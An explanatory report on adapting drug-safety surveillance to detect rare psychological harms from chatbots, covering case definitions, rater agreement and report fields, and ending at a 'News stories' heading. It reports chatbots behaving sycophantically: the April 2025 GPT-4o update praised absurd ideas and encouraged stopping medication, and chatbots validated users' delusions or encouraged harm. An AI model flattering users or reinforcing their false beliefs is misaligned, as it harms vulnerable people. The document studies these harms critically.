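# Detecting rare psychological harms from deployed chatbots with drug-safety surveillance methods

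## How drug-safety surveillance works, and what chatbot harms have in common with side effects

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from patients, relatives, clinicians and manufacturers, search them for unusual patterns, assess individual cases, and test the remaining suspicions with better data. Since 2025, families, psychiatrists and journalists have described people who became delusional, manic or suicidal during long conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, software that learns from large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Several research groups have proposed monitoring chatbots for such harms much as regulators monitor drugs.

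### Why trials miss rare harms

A drug's maker tests it in clinical trials before sale, but these are usually far too small to reveal a harm that affects one user in several thousand. Trial designers choose a size that will show whether the drug works. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, put the usual maximum at about 3,000 participants. Trials also tend to leave out the very old, the very young and people with several illnesses.

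A drug may cause liver failure even if a trial of 3,000 people records no cases. If each participant has a risk p, the chance that none of the n participants is harmed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk after no events in n people, and the formula is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If a drug harms one user in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that a trial of this size will record no cases, and the drug would then harm about 1,000 of the first million people to take it.

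European product information classes a side effect as "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. A trial of 3,000 people in which nobody has the side effect cannot rule out a risk in that range. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 participants. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) shows how little such a result can rule out when the illness is very rare. A company follows 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, and sees no liver failure. The true rate could still be as high as 1 case per 1,000 person-years, which is 100 times the normal rate if liver failure occurs in 1 per 100,000 person-years without the drug.

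The rule also assumes that somebody was looking for harms. If nobody was, the absence of recorded harm sets no upper limit on the risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 methods paper, advises readers of a trial with no events to ask how thoroughly the investigators searched for them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review that found only two trials of mental-health chatbots with explicit monitoring of adverse events, though newer studies have begun to add it.

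### One report's path through the system

A spontaneous report is an unsolicited account of a suspected side effect. In a hypothetical case, a man starts a new migraine tablet and within two weeks believes that his neighbours are filming him. His daughter can report this to the regulator without a doctor's permission and without showing that the tablet caused it. Her form gives the drug, the dose, the dates, the batch number, the reason he took it, his other medicines and what happened next.

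Coders then translate her words into a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that a computer can count similar events together. Coders have some discretion, so one might enter the episode as a persecutory delusion and another as paranoia, and every later count depends on that choice.

The psychiatrist who admitted the man may report his case too, and so may the manufacturer. Unless someone matches the records by age, sex, date and drug, one patient can be counted three times. Companies sometimes add to the problem. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes a European regulator's warning to firms that were downloading reports, reworking them and resubmitting them with no new facts.

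Software then screens the reports by counting how often each drug appears with each reaction and comparing that count with the number expected from other reports or from the ordinary rate of the illness. An excess may be a signal, meaning information that suggests a new possible link and deserves investigation, but it does not prove that the drug caused the reaction. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, which appeared often in reports after Covid-19 vaccination and warranted closer study of the possible link.

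Reviewers then read the individual cases. They check whether the man's suspicions started after he took the tablet, whether they faded when he stopped taking it (dechallenge) and returned if he started again (rechallenge), and whether another medicine could explain them. Reviewers commonly give each case one of six grades. Four are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and the other two are for cases with too little information.

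Even a convincing set of cases leaves out everyone who took the drug and stayed well. A confirmatory study includes them, typically by using medical records or insurance claims to compare users of the drug with similar non-users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a network for such studies, the Sentinel System. If the study confirms the link, the regulator can change the drug's labelling, restrict its use or take it off the market. A study that doesn't confirm the link may prevent a useful drug from being withdrawn.

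The FDA recently renamed the American database of spontaneous reports from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) to the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Most published research uses the old name, including papers as recent as October 2026. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, a University of Minnesota news report from March 2026, the new platform also absorbs the separate vaccine database. The FDA receives about 6 million reports a year across its systems and now publishes them in real time instead of quarterly. CIDRAP found it unclear how the agency would check the reports' credibility at that speed.

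The World Health Organization's global database, VigiBase, held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to the resource profile *VigiBase*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains it as part of an international programme that the WHO dates to 1968. The European Medicines Agency runs EudraVigilance, which takes reports from national regulators and drug companies. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports from patients as well as clinicians.

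### The harms that people attribute to chatbots

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Its symptoms include delusions (fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), hallucinations (perceptions with no outside source) and disorganised speech or behaviour. The chatbot cases consist mostly of delusions, which is one reason some researchers dispute the popular label "AI psychosis". The more cautious term "AI-associated psychosis" covers psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen in connection with chatbot use, without implying that the chatbot caused them.

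*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) finds three recurring themes in the published cases: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a conviction that the AI is conscious or divine, and a romance the user believes is mutual. Most cases begin with everyday use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who opened ChatGPT to help with his son's homework and spent three weeks convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He stopped sleeping and eating properly. The paper also describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She had been losing sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed.

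Other reports concern mania, a period of abnormally high or irritable mood with racing thoughts and little need for sleep. Others concern suicidal crises, and in some of these cases relatives allege that a chatbot encouraged the person. Compulsive use is less dramatic and better studied. People come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, withdraw from others and struggle to stop. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 articles, of which 36 dealt with dependence and only 7 with psychosis. The psychosis articles were largely conceptual.

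Most explanations start from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. It arises at least partly in training, when developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that rate well. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, so the model learns to agree. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that a user who finds the chatbot helpful moves on to personal or philosophical subjects and confides an unusual idea. In their account, the chatbot endorses the idea and may invent facts to support it. The user then grows more certain, talks longer, sleeps less and sees fewer people who might object. This account is plausible but has not been tested as a whole, and its proponents acknowledge that the illness may come first.

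### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public issue after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising absurd ideas, validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

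OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model, and the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward holding sycophancy in check. Pre-release tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

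In drug-safety terms, informal reports from the public revealed a defect that pre-market testing had missed, and the maker withdrew the product within days. Dai and colleagues warn that a fault that affected only a small group of users and made dull screenshots might not surface at all. Complaints about sycophancy spread until OpenAI noticed because it affected nearly everybody and made funny or alarming screenshots. Those complaints showed how the model behaved, but not whether anyone had become ill.

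### Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it strains

The strongest parallel between chatbot harms and drug side effects is that both can be too rare to study until the product is in mass use. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures count people in distress, whatever the cause, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has validated them, but they give a sense of scale. A test group of 3,000 people with the same 0.07% rate would contain about two such users in a week, and about one time in eight it would contain none. Two cases would reveal little about whether the chatbot was the cause, since some people become psychotic or manic whatever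 software they use.

Psychiatric side effects are hard to detect even for drugs. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often subjective, slow to appear and difficult to separate from the illness being treated. Psychological harms from chatbots present the same problems, along with others specific to chatbots.

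Chatbot conversations have no unit of dose comparable to the "50 milligrams twice a day" that a drug report can state. Researchers can count hours or messages, but those counts don't distinguish an hour spent on a spreadsheet formula from an hour spent discussing whether the user is a prophet. Olisaeloka and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to ask what the person used the chatbot for, how much they trusted it, and whether their use clustered around periods of sleeplessness or intoxication.

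A chatbot can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A drug report has a batch number, but someone who fell ill the week of that update would probably have reported only "ChatGPT". Reports filed under one name may therefore concern several different products, and the version at fault may be gone before a signal emerges. Easy updating also helps, since OpenAI could replace the faulty version everywhere within about a day, while no drug manufacturer can do that with tablets people already have at home.

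The tablets in a packet are all alike, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written. Au Yeung and colleagues call this interaction bidirectional because the user shapes the output turn by turn and the output shapes the user's beliefs. A transcript full of persecutory claims could therefore record a cause of illness, a symptom of it, or both.

Illness can also lead people to use chatbots more. Drug researchers call a similar problem confounding by indication. Doctors are more likely to prescribe antidepressants to severely depressed patients, who are already at higher risk of suicide, so the drugs can look more dangerous than they are. The distortion may be worse with chatbots, because a person entering a manic episode sleeps little and has a lot to say, and a chatbot is available all night. Heavy use before a breakdown could therefore be a cause of the breakdown or an early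 sign of it. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of American medical records, found harmful interactions most often among patients in a first episode of psychosis, which is consistent with both explanations.

Finally, nobody prescribes a chatbot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that as of May 2026 the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, so people turn to general-purpose products on their own. A prescription records who received a drug, when and why, and the prescriber often sees the patient again. For chatbots, the companies hold the nearest equivalent to these records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had to rely on self-reported cases recruited through channels with limited reach, and it urges companies to share anonymised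 data on harms and borderline events with independent researchers and health authorities.

Unlike tablets, chatbots leave a verbatim record of the exposure. Clinicians who treated the 26-year-old woman could read her chat log, in which the chatbot had assured her that she was not crazy.

### Earlier proposals to monitor AI like a drug

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, coined "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 to mean studying, monitoring and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Embí (2024) describes it as "akin to pharmacovigilance". He had in mind tools such as software that predicts which patients will develop postpartum depression. He warned in the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people who use it.

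Balendran and colleagues developed the idea under five headings from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, judgement of cause, and publication of known harms. In place of dechallenge and rechallenge, they suggested rerunning the system under the conditions where it failed and removing its components one at a time to find the faulty one. This suits a program that misreads scans, because the error is in the output. It covers only part of a chatbot case, because engineers can replay a conversation to see whether the model gives the same dangerous reply but cannot replay the user's response to it.

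Later proposals cover products the public uses directly. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme to AI-related mental health harms. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) goes further and argues that companion chatbots should need approval before sale, and that recall is the urgent tool because so many are already in use. Dai and colleagues describe a mechanism in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. In their speculative example for ChatGPT, users submit transcripts with notes, and evidence of widespread dangerous sycophancy leads OpenAI to restore an earlier version. They knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for any AI system.

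## Defining a case and what a report must record

Anyone pooling chatbot reports must first decide which ones describe the same harm. Drug-safety staff use a case definition, the written criteria a report must meet to count as a case of a given harm. Chatbot harms have no agreed definition yet. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that people already use "AI psychosis" to mean mania without psychotic symptoms, emotional dependence, or a chatbot's ordinary errors. They want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have lived through such episodes to agree on a working definition, perhaps through a Delphi process. In that process, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

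### How a loose definition distorts the count

Suppose a regulator expects 10 new cases of delusions a year among a chatbot's users in one city, based on the ordinary rate of the illness, and receives reports of 30. Three times the expected number is worth investigating. Now suppose the regulator also counts people who use the chatbot heavily or worry a great deal about AI, and finds 200 of them, as expected. The total becomes 230 against an expected 210. The excess is still 20 cases, but it is now only about 10% of the expected number, which is easy to put down to chance.

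A loose definition can also create a signal where there is no harm. If a hospital counts every patient whose notes contain both "delusion" and "AI", the total will rise when AI is prominent in the news. Patients work what they read and hear into their delusions, and psychiatrists who have read the same articles start recording mentions of AI. A stricter definition can miss cases, because requiring a psychiatrist's diagnosis excludes everyone who never saw a psychiatrist.

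### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object

*Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026) sorts cases by what the chatbot did.

A chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off psychotic symptoms in a previously healthy person. One father came to believe in reality-altering mathematical formulas over more than 300 hours of conversation. It is an amplifier if it makes existing symptoms worse, as when an Australian woman in early psychosis deteriorated after a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs. It is a co-author if it helps develop a harmful story over many exchanges. A companion chatbot encouraged the plan of the man who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, meaning to kill the Queen. It is the object of the delusion if the person's beliefs are about the chatbot itself. A Florida man grieved for a ChatGPT persona he could no longer reach, and his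 grief ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

The catalyst role matters most to a regulator and is the hardest to establish. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous calls it very rare and warns that press accounts may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. Munkholm and Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describe a better-documented possible case. A student in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then for deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. His psychiatrists found no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no physical disorder. Seven months after discharge he was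 free of symptoms and working full-time. But first manic episodes often occur at about his age, and a single case can't show whether he would have had one without ChatGPT.

The roles also overlap because they describe different aspects of a case. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" depend on whether the person was ill before, "object" on what the delusion is about, and "co-author" on how a plan or story developed. A previously healthy man who comes to believe that his chatbot is a goddess, and plans a crime with its help, fits three of the four. A reporting scheme would do better to record these aspects separately than to make each reporter pick one role.

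### Delusions about AI in people who never used a chatbot

People have long had delusions about whatever technology was current. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, list radio, television, computer chips and satellites among the earlier themes. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts or choosing content to harass them. A man who believes that an AI is tracking him through the street lights may never have used a chatbot. If he hasn't, a chatbot conversation cannot have made him ill, and his case does not belong in a count of chatbot harms.

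A looser case definition can greatly increase the count. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of American medical records, kept a separate category for patients whose delusions featured AI but who had no documented chatbot use. That category held 28 patients, as many as the category for psychosis worsened by chatbot use, so a definition that included both would have doubled the count. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, a study of Quebec court decisions, included any delusion that referred to AI, algorithms or technological surveillance. That definition suits a study of how such beliefs relate to dangerousness, but the resulting total is of little use for measuring harm from chatbots.

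Delusions about AI in people who don't use chatbots are worth counting separately. If these delusions increase as quickly among non-users as among users, news coverage is a more likely explanation than the chatbots themselves. However, some users will be misclassified as non-users if their psychiatrists never asked about chatbots.

Augustin and colleagues define cases more narrowly, reserving "AI-associated delusions" for lasting false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together through sustained interaction. This excludes the man with the street lights, but it also requires investigators to decide that the chatbot helped build the belief before they count the case. Surveillance is supposed to investigate whether the chatbot contributed, so the definition is better suited to research on mechanisms.

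### A new condition, an old one or a media label

Researchers also disagree about whether psychosis linked to chatbot use is a distinct condition. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues that it is, because people with schizophrenia typically hear or see things that have no outside source, whereas the chatbot user gives a delusional meaning to real text and the chatbot then reinforces it. Au Yeung and colleagues, who set out the arguments on both sides, add that the reported cases seldom include the disorganised speech of classical psychosis. These users withdraw from other people but talk intensely to the chatbot, and they willingly let it make decisions for them, whereas patients with classical delusions of control feel an unwelcome outside force. A practical argument for recognising a distinct condition is that a recognised name prompts doctors to ask about it, as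 happened with gaming disorder after the main diagnostic manuals included it.

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* takes the opposite view, that this is a familiar illness in contemporary form. Doctors can already record chatbot use as a stressor and use an existing diagnosis, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder. This view is more convincing on symptoms. Psychiatrists have long recognised delusional disorder, in which hallucinations are minor or absent, and patients have long found personal messages in real broadcasts. But chatbots, unlike television, can reply to users and elaborate on their theories. Augustin and colleagues leave open whether these replies are a new mechanism or intensify an old one, and the published cases cannot settle the question.

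Torous regards "AI psychosis" as a media label. He treats psychosis, and news coverage led him to expect a surge of patients, which he did not see. He thinks people apply the phrase whenever AI is involved, which obscures the few cases in which a chatbot may have been the trigger. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma objects to the phrase's causal claim and prefers "AI-associated psychosis". He compares chatbot use to the frequent showers one of his patients takes when manic, which nobody thinks cause the mania. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, keep the phrase but use it only as a description.

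*Digital Adverse Events* proposes dropping "psychosis" from the name. It defines a digital adverse event as any unintended harm to a person's thinking, mood, behaviour, relationships or mental health that is linked in time with using a digital system, whatever the cause. The proposal sorts these events by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. The term suits a reporting form because "adverse event" has the same neutral meaning in drug safety, and because the form would also capture dependence and withdrawal from other people. It is far too broad for counting, because a single total would consist mostly of common, milder problems and a tripling of delusions could go unnoticed.

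A surveillance scheme can count delusions, mania and suicidal crises under existing descriptions, and record chatbot use next to them, without waiting for the dispute to end. The label "AI psychosis" can still affect what people report. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may interpret their experiences through a term they came across online or in a chatbot conversation. It is safer for a form to ask what the person believed and did than whether they had AI psychosis.

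### Levels of certainty

Vaccine researchers also had to work with reports of very uneven quality. The Brighton Collaboration, which *The Logic of Surveillance Guidelines* describes as a global network of vaccine-safety experts, writes case definitions with levels of certainty. Level 1 is the most certain, and level 5 means the event is not a case.

*Neonatal encephalopathy* defines a brain disorder of newborns at three levels of certainty. A baby with seizures or abnormal alertness meets level 3 ("possible"). If the baby also has either poor muscle tone or trouble breathing, the case reaches level 2 ("probable"), and with both it reaches level 1 ("definite"). *Neonatal seizures* instructs users to start at the lowest level and move up only as far as the evidence allows. It has a separate category for reports that lack the information to decide, so that users do not count them as non-cases.

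The following ladder applies this pattern to chatbot-associated delusions. It is an illustration only, and nobody has tested it.

| Level | Evidence of the delusion | Evidence of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clinician examined the person and recorded a fixed false belief | A dated chat log shows use before or during the episode |
| 2 | A clinician examined the person and recorded a fixed false belief | The person or a relative describes the use, but there is no log |
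| 3 | The person or someone close gives a detailed account of the belief and of how the person met contrary evidence, but no clinician examined them | A log or a description |
| 4 | The report mentions delusions or "AI psychosis" with too little detail to judge | Or the report leaves it unclear whether the person used a chatbot |
| 5 (not a case) | The belief was a joke, fiction or role-play, or a clinician found no delusion | Or the person used no chatbot; any delusion about AI goes into a separate count |

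The 26-year-old woman whose doctors could read her chat log would reach level 1. A newspaper story based on a long transcript would reach level 3 at best unless a clinician had also examined the person, because a log records what someone typed but not the state they were in. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) observe in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write much the same words while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to doubt.

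None of the levels measures cause, and even the woman's level 1 case has other possible explanations.

The ladder keeps the illness and the exposure in separate columns so that investigators can later compare users with non-users. Brighton definitions also separate the two. *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* describes how physicians in Addis Ababa applied them to hospital patients whether or not those patients had received a Covid-19 vaccine. If chatbot use were part of the definition, non-users could never meet it, and the comparison would be meaningless.

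### Whether two readers agree

A definition is of little use if two people who apply it to the same report reach different answers. The obvious check is the percentage of reports on which they agree, but some agreement comes from luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two raters decide whether each of 100 reports describes a delusion.

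| | Rater B: delusion | Rater B: no delusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: delusion | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater A: no delusion | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 71 of the 100 reports, 40 labelled "delusion" and 31 labelled "no delusion". If each rater had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would be expected to choose "delusion" for 0.55 × 0.54 = 29.7% of the reports and "no delusion" for 0.45 × 0.46 = 20.7%, for a total chance agreement of 50.4%. Kappa is (0.71 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.42. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement.

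When raters agree only moderately, the number of cases can vary widely with the counting rule. Here, 40 reports count as describing a delusion if both raters must say so, and 69 if one rater is enough. If one person coded the reports on one chatbot and a stricter colleague coded those on another, a difference that size could be mistaken for a signal.

Real reports of chatbot harm give similar results. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of raters with clinical experience code 185 accounts. The raters agreed on delusions 70.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. This kappa is higher than in the invented example, probably because the raters had four answers to choose from, including "possibly mentioned", which makes chance agreement less likely. Percent agreement is not enough to judge reliability by itself. Raters agreed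 on 93.5% of reports both for loss of sleep and for harm to others, but kappa was 0.80 for sleep and only 0.27 for harm to others. Harm to others was so rare that two raters could mark it absent almost every time and agree on about nine reports in ten by chance.

Raters can disagree even when a definition is carefully worded. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) defined endorsing a delusion in a chat message as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and hypotheticals. Three human raters still reached a multi-rater kappa of only 0.60 for chatbots' messages and 0.53 for users' messages. Many studies have another rater settle disagreements, which produces a single count, but a different person might have settled them differently. The medical-records study used such a tiebreaker and reported only the percentage agreement, 86.1% for its main categories,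 so readers cannot tell how much of that agreement was due to chance.

### What standard coding terms leave out

Once a report qualifies, a coder must assign it standard terms from MedDRA, which has five levels. The lowest contains tens of thousands of phrases close to the words people use in reports. Each phrase maps to one preferred term, such as "Delusion of grandeur", and analysts usually count at this level. Preferred terms belong to progressively broader groups, up to classes such as psychiatric disorders. Standard searches gather related terms, so an analyst looking for psychosis will also find a case coded as paranoia.

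This would work fairly well for the symptoms in chatbot reports, but it would not preserve what the chatbot did. The code "Delusion of grandeur" fits both the student with his stock-market method and a patient who has never used a chatbot. It does not record whether the chatbot endorsed the belief, presented itself as conscious or advised the person to stop taking medication. Those details stay in the free text, so a program that only counts codes will miss them.

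Researchers who study a newly described illness often have to search the free text of reports. *Multisystem Inflammatory Syndrome in Children Following COVID-19 Vaccination* searched the codes and narratives of American vaccine reports for eight wordings of the syndrome's name, removed duplicates and graded the remaining reports by the Brighton criteria. "AI psychosis" has at least as many variants. A chatbot reporting scheme could keep MedDRA for symptoms and add a short second list for the chatbot's behaviour, with entries such as "endorsed the belief", "challenged the belief" and "encouraged harm". Coders should choose entries based on what the chatbot wrote and leave the question of how the harm came about to later reviewers.

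### The minimum contents of a report

Drug regulators generally accept a report that identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected product and an event. A useful chatbot report needs more, because there is no prescription or packet to check later for missing details.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product | Analysts cannot compare chatbots without it. The entry should say whether the person typed or spoke, and whether it was a companion app. |
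| Model version and date of use | Few users know their version, but the date lets the company look it up. |
| Hours of use | Hours per day, number of weeks and time of day together stand in for a dose. |
| Date of first symptoms | It shows whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. |
| Date of report | A gap between illness and report shows how much the person had to remember, and a cluster of reports can be checked against the news. |
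| Sleep | Lost sleep can trigger mania, be an early sign of it, or result from talking to a chatbot all night, so the order of events matters. |
| Drugs | Stimulants, cannabis, other substances or a recent change in medication may explain the episode. |
| Psychiatric history | Without the person's own history and the family's, nobody can tell a catalyst from an amplifier. |
| Chat log | It preserves what the chatbot wrote and when, which memory will not. |
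| Who is reporting | A deluded person may not recognise the delusion, while a relative sees the behaviour but often not the conversation. |
| What prompted the report | A news story, a lawsuit or a doctor's question can bring in old cases that look like a new increase. |

Reporters can easily neglect the entry for drugs once a chatbot seems the obvious cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the chatbot had backed the patient's delusions, but the clinicians considered it one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. A report that mentioned only the chatbot would have made the case look much simpler.

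The form that relatives used to contribute to Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues' 185 accounts had no questions about earlier diagnoses, sleep, drugs or hours of use, so the absence of any previous illness from such an account is not evidence that the person was well. A better form would include these questions, with "no" and "don't know" as separate answers. Au Yeung and colleagues would also ask what happened during periods without the chatbot.

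Few relatives will be able to complete all eleven fields, and requiring every field would lose reports. It is more practical to accept an incomplete report, place it at level 4 if necessary, and ask the reporter for the rest later. The chat log needs particular care because it may contain very private information. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends that clinicians file brief reports of suspected episodes and invite patients to donate their transcripts with consent. Researchers would store names separately from the text, work in secure systems and, ideally, link the transcripts to records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

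## Collecting reports from official channels, support groups and the news

Most accounts of psychological harm from chatbots have reached researchers through a support group's website, news stories, or databases of news stories. Regulators also run reporting schemes for drugs, medical devices and some AI systems, but few chatbot cases fit them. Each route collects reports from only certain people, which limits what anyone can conclude from the totals.

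### A support group's 185 accounts

The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people affected by chatbots, has a reporting form on its website. Morrin and colleagues, at King's College London, analysed the responses that arrived between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. They began with 137 first-hand accounts from users and 100 second-hand accounts from other people. Removing duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Parents, siblings and other close relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts, and partners wrote 27.

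Raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%). Of those 102, 50 (49.0%) described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 accounts, 105 mentioned social isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

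These percentages describe people who wrote to one website, not the share of chatbot users who become delusional, or even the share of harmed users who do. A case entered the data only if someone suspected the chatbot, found the group and chose to write to it. Of the accounts, 127 came from North America and four from Asia and Africa combined. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, a blog post from April 2026, points out that most people have never heard of the group and so will never report to it. The data also contain little about chatbots responding well. Only three accounts mentioned a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs, and people whom a chatbot talked out of a delusion have little reason to contact a support group.

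First-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that they could almost come from separate studies.

| Feature | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Suspected first episode of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
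| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% |

Part of the gap arises because people who have lost insight do not recognise that they are ill, so few of them will fill in such a form. First-hand accounts therefore come mostly from people who kept or regained their insight, and include all eight reported recoveries. Relatives can also write about people who are still deluded or who have died. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may be more likely to report severe or conspicuous cases.

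Relatives have often not seen the conversation, which would explain why 20 users but only one relative or friend described a chatbot encouraging harm.

The second-hand form probably widened the gap further. It had direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships and whether they had described the AI as conscious or alive. It also had a list of 13 harms to tick, including isolation, delusions, divorce and loss of child custody. Ticking a box is easier than thinking to mention a harm, so listed harms are likely to appear more often than unlisted ones. All 11 divorces and five losses of custody came from second-hand accounts. The figure for earlier diagnoses is low because there was no question about them.

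A pooled percentage therefore depends on what share of the accounts come from relatives and friends. Isolation appears in 57% of all accounts. With the same rates within each group, the figure would have been about 71% if relatives and friends had written three-quarters of the accounts, and about 44% if users had. An appeal aimed at worried parents could raise the percentage even if chatbots' effects on people stayed the same.

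Only 86 accounts gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT received both the sycophantic GPT-4o update and memory across conversations in April, but that the cluster may just reflect growing use. The form opened in August 2025, so families would also have been more likely to report a recent crisis than one from 2023.

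The support group gathered the accounts before the researchers had any hypotheses, and its chief executive, Etienne Brisson, is a co-author who helped to prepare the data. The King's College researchers coded and analysed the accounts independently, and the group received no fee. Any influence the group had would have come mainly from the wording of the form and from who heard about it, and independent coding cannot correct for either. The group removed names and contact details before sharing the accounts, which protected people's privacy but left the researchers unable to check a diagnosis, request a chat log or follow up the four deaths.

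Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection and rule out conclusions about prevalence or cause. They also warn that an outcome missing from an account may still have occurred. The study does show that many people who did not know one another describe similar episodes, and it identifies details worth asking about in better studies. ChatGPT's 68% share of the accounts is weak evidence that it is riskier than other chatbots, because it is also by far the most widely used.

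### News stories

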